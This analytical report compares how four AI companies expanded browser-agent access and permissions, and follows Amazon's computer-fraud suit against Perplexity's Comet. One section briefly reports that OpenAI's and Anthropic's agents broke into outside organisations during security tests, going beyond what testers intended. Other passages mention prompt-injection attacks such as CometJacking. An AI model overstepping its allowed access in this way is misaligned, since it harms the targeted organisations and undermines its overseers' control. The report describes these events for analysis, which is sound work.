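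It is unclear whether Google's paid plans already include that many eligible people. In the autumn of 2026, auto browse was available to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in two countries. Google's reach depends on how many of them have received the feature, and without that number it could be anywhere from well below Claude's to above it. The three billion figure indicates how quickly Google could overtake everyone if it removed the subscription requirement, which it has so far kept. When auto browse launched, Jacobs noted that Google had announced no plans to offer it to free users.

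Perplexity was the quickest to lift its limits on who could use its agent, but Anthropic's agent appears to have reached more people, based on the available figures. Claude's extension has several times as many installations as Comet's free Android app, even though it has always been open only to paying customers.

### Competing judgements of who was ahead

Google and Anthropic both presented themselves as cautious, and the dates when each company opened its agent to different groups of users support the view that both were slower and more careful than OpenAI. OpenAI had an agent on most of its paid plans before Anthropic's pilot began, and while Google's was still available only to people paying $249.99 a month.

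Anthropic and Google let their agents use testers' logged-in sessions, where the risk is greatest, before OpenAI did. Anthropic let Claude work in its testers' own accounts 56 days before Atlas came out, and Google had done the same with Mariner's testers the previous year. OpenAI kept its agent in a separate browser for nine months. Roughly speaking, Anthropic was careful about who got its agent but gave that agent more access than its rivals gave theirs.

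Not everyone saw OpenAI as the leader. In *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, Stan (2026) described OpenAI as cutting side projects to chase Anthropic. Stan was writing about the companies' wider competition, but the browser dates are consistent with that description. OpenAI's Chrome extension came 254 days after Anthropic's, and Atlas, which OpenAI had launched between the two, was about to close.

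BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) judged that Atlas was already behind Comet and Chrome because it was only ever available on the Mac. When Atlas launched in October 2025, Altman said OpenAI wanted to bring it to Windows and phones "as quickly as we can", Axios reported. Comet had reached Windows, Mac, Android and iPhone by the spring of 2026. BGR's criticism is fair to Atlas but a little hard on OpenAI, whose ChatGPT agent had run in a remote browser since July 2025 and so worked regardless of the user's own browser.

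Anthropic and Google look most cautious about purchases. By August 2026, Anthropic had become one of the more permissive companies in how often its agent, Claude, must stop and ask, but it was the strictest of the four on whether the agent may spend money. Whether Anthropic counts as fast or slow depends on which of these matters more. For most users of a work account, it is probably how often Claude must ask, because that affects their messages and documents.

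Perplexity has the best claim to have moved fastest. It was first to give free users an agent, and first to give a whole paid plan an agent in the user's own browser. These two steps expose the most people to the most risk. However, Perplexity was the third company to start, six months after Google. PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost* (2025) reports that, according to Perplexity, demand outran its invitations "no matter how fast" it sent them. The Keyword thought that making Comet free could give Perplexity an early advantage in winning users, but that advantage is harder to find in the later numbers.

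AI Central's May 2026 newsletter article *Open Sesame!* focused more on where the companies ended up than on which moved fastest. It argued that Perplexity, Anthropic and OpenAI had all made the same basic decision to put an agent inside the user's signed-in sessions, despite aiming at different customers. It should have included Google, which launched auto browse in January. It also dated OpenAI's entry from the Chrome extension, although Atlas had offered the same access in October 2025. With those corrections, all four companies had agents working in signed-in sessions by 28 January 2026.

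AI Central predicted that no company would retreat from the browser because the signed-in session was too valuable to give up. OpenAI's actions in the following months partly support this. While it limited its new cloud browser to public pages, its Chrome extension kept working in users' accounts.

The companies still differed on who could use their agents, and only Perplexity had opened its agent to everyone for free. Their payment policies were diverging. By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced a wallet for its agents, while Anthropic still prohibited purchases.

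## What drove the differences

The four companies mostly attributed their pace to safety and the need to learn from real use. Outsiders have suggested competition, European rules and computing costs. Two other explanations are plausible, though companies rarely mention them. A company with more users has more to lose from a scandal, and an agent in a remote browser usually puts fewer accounts at risk than one in the user's own browser. Each explanation implies that certain companies should have widened permissions first, so the dates can count against some explanations, but four companies are too few to prove any.

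### Safety judgement

If safety judgement had determined the timing, companies would have widened permissions after better test results and narrowed them after bad news. Anthropic comes closest to this pattern. It published lower attack rates when it widened permissions in November 2025 and August 2026, but none when it opened the extension to every paid plan in December 2025.

Outsiders can't run the same check on OpenAI or Google, because neither seems to have published an attack rate for its browser agent. Both described their safeguards at launch, so they had thought about the risk, but this doesn't show that a test result decided the launch date. Perplexity made Comet free one day after Brave reported a second flaw in it, so the date of the free release probably didn't depend on security findings.

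Security findings had more effect on what the agents could do than on who could use them. Perplexity, for example, cut off its assistant's access to local files after Zenity's report. There is no sign that any of the four companies took an agent away from a group of users because of a flaw. Blocking one action loses a company fewer sales than turning customers away, so a company might restrict actions first whether it cared mainly about sales or about safety.

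### The summer 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. If such incidents drove consumer releases, the companies would probably have released little in August.

The companies released many browser features in July and August. Google connected Spark to users' own Chrome browsers on 30 July and brought auto browse to Android phones on 18 August, the same day OpenAI announced its first training pause. OpenAI let its cloud browser sign in to websites on 25 August, and Anthropic announced automatic approval the next day. The companies may have planned to go even faster, but none of them announced that it was postponing a browser feature.

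They could reasonably have thought the incidents had little to do with browsing. The incidents happened during security tests, whereas the main danger to someone shopping or answering email is indirect prompt injection. That argument is weaker for automatic approval. Agents in the tests went beyond what their testers intended, and automatic approval now relies on software to catch a consumer agent that does the same.

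With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI added extra monitoring for agents that misread instructions, and this may have been a response. The training pauses could also delay the models behind future agents, but any delay would not show up in the 2026 dates for browser features.

### Users and reputation

If exposure mattered most, Google should have been the slowest, because Chrome has three billion users, followed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. The actual order nearly matches. Perplexity gave a whole paid plan an agent in users' own browsers in July 2025, OpenAI in October, Anthropic in November and Google in January 2026. The only mismatch is that OpenAI did so 34 days before Anthropic.

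That is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 24 possible orders for four companies, four match the prediction at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a match one time in six. The match is also worse on another milestone, since OpenAI had an agent on nearly all its paid plans in August 2025, before any of the others.

How much a customer could lose may better explain how the companies treated employers, because one employee's agent can leak a whole company's data. OpenAI and Anthropic both left their agents off by default for Enterprise customers. OpenAI later reversed that default for ChatGPT Work, even though its business customers had no less to lose.

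### Where the agent runs

Companies seem to have released agents to fewer people at first when the agents ran in the user's own browser rather than a remote one. OpenAI offered Operator, which used a remote browser, to everyone on one subscription plan on its first day, whereas Anthropic began with 1,000 people for its agent in the user's own browser. Google limited Mariner to selected testers while it ran in their own Chrome, and moved it to remote machines when it opened the agent to subscribers.

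Comet is a clear exception, since it worked in the user's signed-in browser and spread fastest. OpenAI's behaviour in July 2026 doesn't fit well either, because it put the tighter limit on the agent with less access. It restricted its new cloud browser to public pages while its Chrome extension kept working in users' accounts.

Companies also chose where their agents ran. Google already owned a browser, and an extension let Anthropic reach Chrome users without building its own browser. If a company chose a remote browser because it was safer, then location and safety judgement are the same explanation.

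Location mattered in another way in 2026, when it decided an appeal over whether Perplexity had broken an anti-hacking law.

### Amazon's suit and the injunction

Amazon objected to Comet before Perplexity released it. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to mark the assistant's visits in the user-agent string, a short label that identifies a browser to a site. Marking them would have let Amazon block the assistant without blocking human shoppers.

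Amazon's objections went beyond Perplexity. PPC Land reported that in August 2025 Amazon changed its robots.txt file, which lists where bots may go on a site, to restrict Google's Mariner and bots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October. Amazon accused Perplexity of deliberately hiding Comet's assistant, and of claiming broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. It also complained that shoppers using Comet could not add a product to a delivery they had already arranged.

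Perplexity replied publicly on 4 November that "Amazon should love this", because easier shopping means more sales. It argued that Amazon cared more about showing people advertisements and sponsored results, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Amazon had launched a competing shopping chatbot, Rufus, and was testing another competitor, Buy For Me, which buys from other companies' websites inside Amazon's app. Amazon said that apps making purchases from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, a standard that would also apply to Buy For Me.

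Amazon sued Perplexity the same day in San Francisco. Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The complaint also cited press coverage of LayerX's CometJacking attack and of Comet's trouble with phishing emails, according to PPC Land.

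On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She called it a close question, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there.

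Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit appeals court to do so. That court agreed before the order took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so Perplexity never had to comply.

### The Ninth Circuit's decision

Perplexity did not seem to be winning when the appeal was argued on 11 June. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) described the panel as sceptical and struggling with both sides' arguments. The panel still cancelled the injunction on 4 August.

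The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US anti-hacking law. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information from it. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains.

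When a user asks Comet's assistant to find a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Amazon argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed them. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser feature that fills in a saved address.

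The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system and held that, under this law, only a person can do that. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, and the assistant was a tool, "however advanced", so the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. By contrast, in an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's site.

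The law's criminal penalties also counted against Amazon, because US courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading of the law could have made people criminally liable for using the assistant. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its security concerns and its claim that the assistant might not choose the best price. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

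The panel ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under two laws, on the facts so far. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open claims under contract law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs). A company whose servers contacted a website directly, or that controlled its agent more closely, might lose a similar case.

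In a footnote, the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's post, asked in his comments on it where this leaves Perplexity's users. If they are the ones accessing the site, Amazon might have claims against them. Amazon has little reason to sue people for buying from it, though it could close their accounts.

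Treating the assistant's actions as the user's makes sense when the user has asked for a product, but much less so when a hidden instruction has made the assistant send the user's email to a stranger. The judges did not have to decide the second kind of case.

### The claims still pending

On 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona, who writes for the legal website FindLaw. The court left the decision in place on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) summarised the accusation as Perplexity telling the judges something that its own servers contradicted, and wrote that Amazon was now relying on contract law.

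Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). A claim about employees could avoid the objection that a tool is not a person.

By 1 December the judge had cut parts of the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August decision depended on the user's computer making the connection to Amazon. If Comet works differently on an iPhone, the same law could produce a different result there. This may be what Amazon meant about Perplexity's servers, but that is a guess.

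### Whether the companies responded

There is no clear sign that any of the four changed its agent's permissions because of the case. If they had been following it closely, they would have been wary of more autonomous agents and of direct connections from a company's servers, both of which the Ninth Circuit had marked as legally risky. Wilson Sonsini advised developers to avoid direct connections.

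OpenAI did the opposite three weeks after the decision, letting its cloud browser, which runs on remote computers, sign in to users' accounts. Anthropic announced automatic approval the next day. In September OpenAI launched dots, which also run in the cloud and keep working between conversations. The companies may have thought lawsuits unlikely, or may have planned these features long before August.

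Anthropic's ban on purchases is the best candidate for a response to Amazon's case against Perplexity. Anthropic introduced it sometime between August 2025 and 2 August 2026, a period that includes both the suit and the injunction. But Amazon also objected to agents browsing its store without identifying themselves, which a ban on purchases would not address. The ban was still in force in November, after Perplexity won its appeal. Anthropic could have been worried about the remaining contract claims, or simply about agents spending people's money.

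Google's agent has left the final payment step to the user since it launched in January 2026, after Amazon had sued but before the injunction. In December 2025, Parker had already described handing payments back to the user as a safeguard against mistakes and attacks.

Merchants can restrict agents without help from a court or the agents' developers. On 20 September 2026 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon's spokesperson defended the block in almost the same words the company had used about Comet. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods.

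If blocks like this spread, what an agent can do in a shop may depend more on the shop than on the agent's settings. AI companies would also have a reason to make agreements with merchants, as OpenAI and Google had already done for their checkout systems. Amazon seemed open to one. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told investors the day before the cease-and-desist letter that it was "having conversations" with possible agent partners.

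### Competition and income

In the 118 days between Perplexity making Comet free in October 2025 and Google launching auto browse in January 2026, all four companies made their agents available to more people or gave the agents more access.

Four companies with different tests and security records all decided within the same four months that their agents were ready. Competition explains this better than coincidence does. But models were also improving across the industry, and Anthropic opened its extension to all Max subscribers on the day it released Opus 4.5. Better models could have given every company a reason to move at about the same time, even if none was watching the others.

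None of the four companies said it widened a permission because of competition. Stan believed OpenAI was cutting side projects to chase Anthropic, but he is an outsider. Srinivas came closest to admitting a commercial motive for Perplexity when he spoke of reaching tens to hundreds of millions of people and building advertising profiles from their browsing. Needing that many users would give Perplexity good reason to offer its agent for free.

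The other three kept their browser agents for paying customers, which is consistent with wanting to sell subscriptions. Shopping income explains the differences less consistently. It fits OpenAI, which built a checkout and later a wallet, and Anthropic, which had no comparable checkout business and banned purchases. But Google is building a checkout too, and its browser agent still leaves payment to the user. Perplexity's assistant bought from Amazon, which wanted it off the site.

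### Reliability and cost

In December 2025 The Verge tested browser agents and found none dependable on complex tasks. That is unsurprising because a long task gives an agent more chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish 82% of 10-step tasks but only 36% of 50-step tasks.

Despite poor reliability, Anthropic opened its extension to every paid plan that same month, and Google launched auto browse the month after. The companies asked users to check the results. Poor reliability may explain why they kept asking for confirmation before important steps, but fear of prompt injection would explain it too. As of late 2026, The Verge's result is nearly a year old, and the models have improved a good deal since.

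The influence of cost is clearer in the caps on use. OpenAI allowed ten times as many ChatGPT agent messages on its more expensive plan, and Google allowed ten times as many auto browse tasks on its own. These caps follow what people pay rather than how much harm a hijacked agent could do to them.

Android Authority's report on the closure of Project Mariner in May 2026 suggested two possible reasons, the computing cost of agents that work from screenshots and the overlap with Google's newer products. The overlap seems the better explanation. By then Google was offering auto browse on a much cheaper plan, so few people had a reason to pay $249.99 a month for Mariner. If computing cost had been the main problem, Google would be unlikely to have launched Gemini Spark 15 days later, because Spark also has a remote browser and can run up to 15 tasks at once, compared with Mariner's ten. Google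 may still have wanted to stop paying for two similar services. There is no sign that a security problem led to the closure.

### Decisions with several good explanations

The dates of some decisions fit two or more explanations about equally well. The table separates what each company said from what outsiders can infer.

| Decision | What the company said | Explanations that also fit |
|---|---|---|
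| Google kept auto browse to paying subscribers in two countries through autumn 2026 | The feature is experimental | Reputation, cost, subscription income |
| Anthropic opened its extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025 | Attacks succeeded less often | Competition, a more capable model |
| Anthropic banned purchases | Gave no reason | Safety judgement, merchants' resistance, no shopping business |
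| Perplexity made Comet free | Demand had outrun its invitations | Competition, less reputation to lose |
| Google closed Mariner | Sent users to Gemini Agent | Cost, overlap with newer products |
| Google and OpenAI left European countries out of some launches | Google gave no reason | Local law, reputation |

Law is the obvious explanation for the European exclusions, but European law doesn't explain why Google left out Nigeria, and Perplexity offered Comet worldwide. When OpenAI launched dots, it excluded only Pro subscribers in the European countries concerned, and Business Premium customers there could use them. If law was the reason, it was probably law that protects consumers more than businesses. OpenAI may also have been more willing to try a new agent on customers with an IT department.
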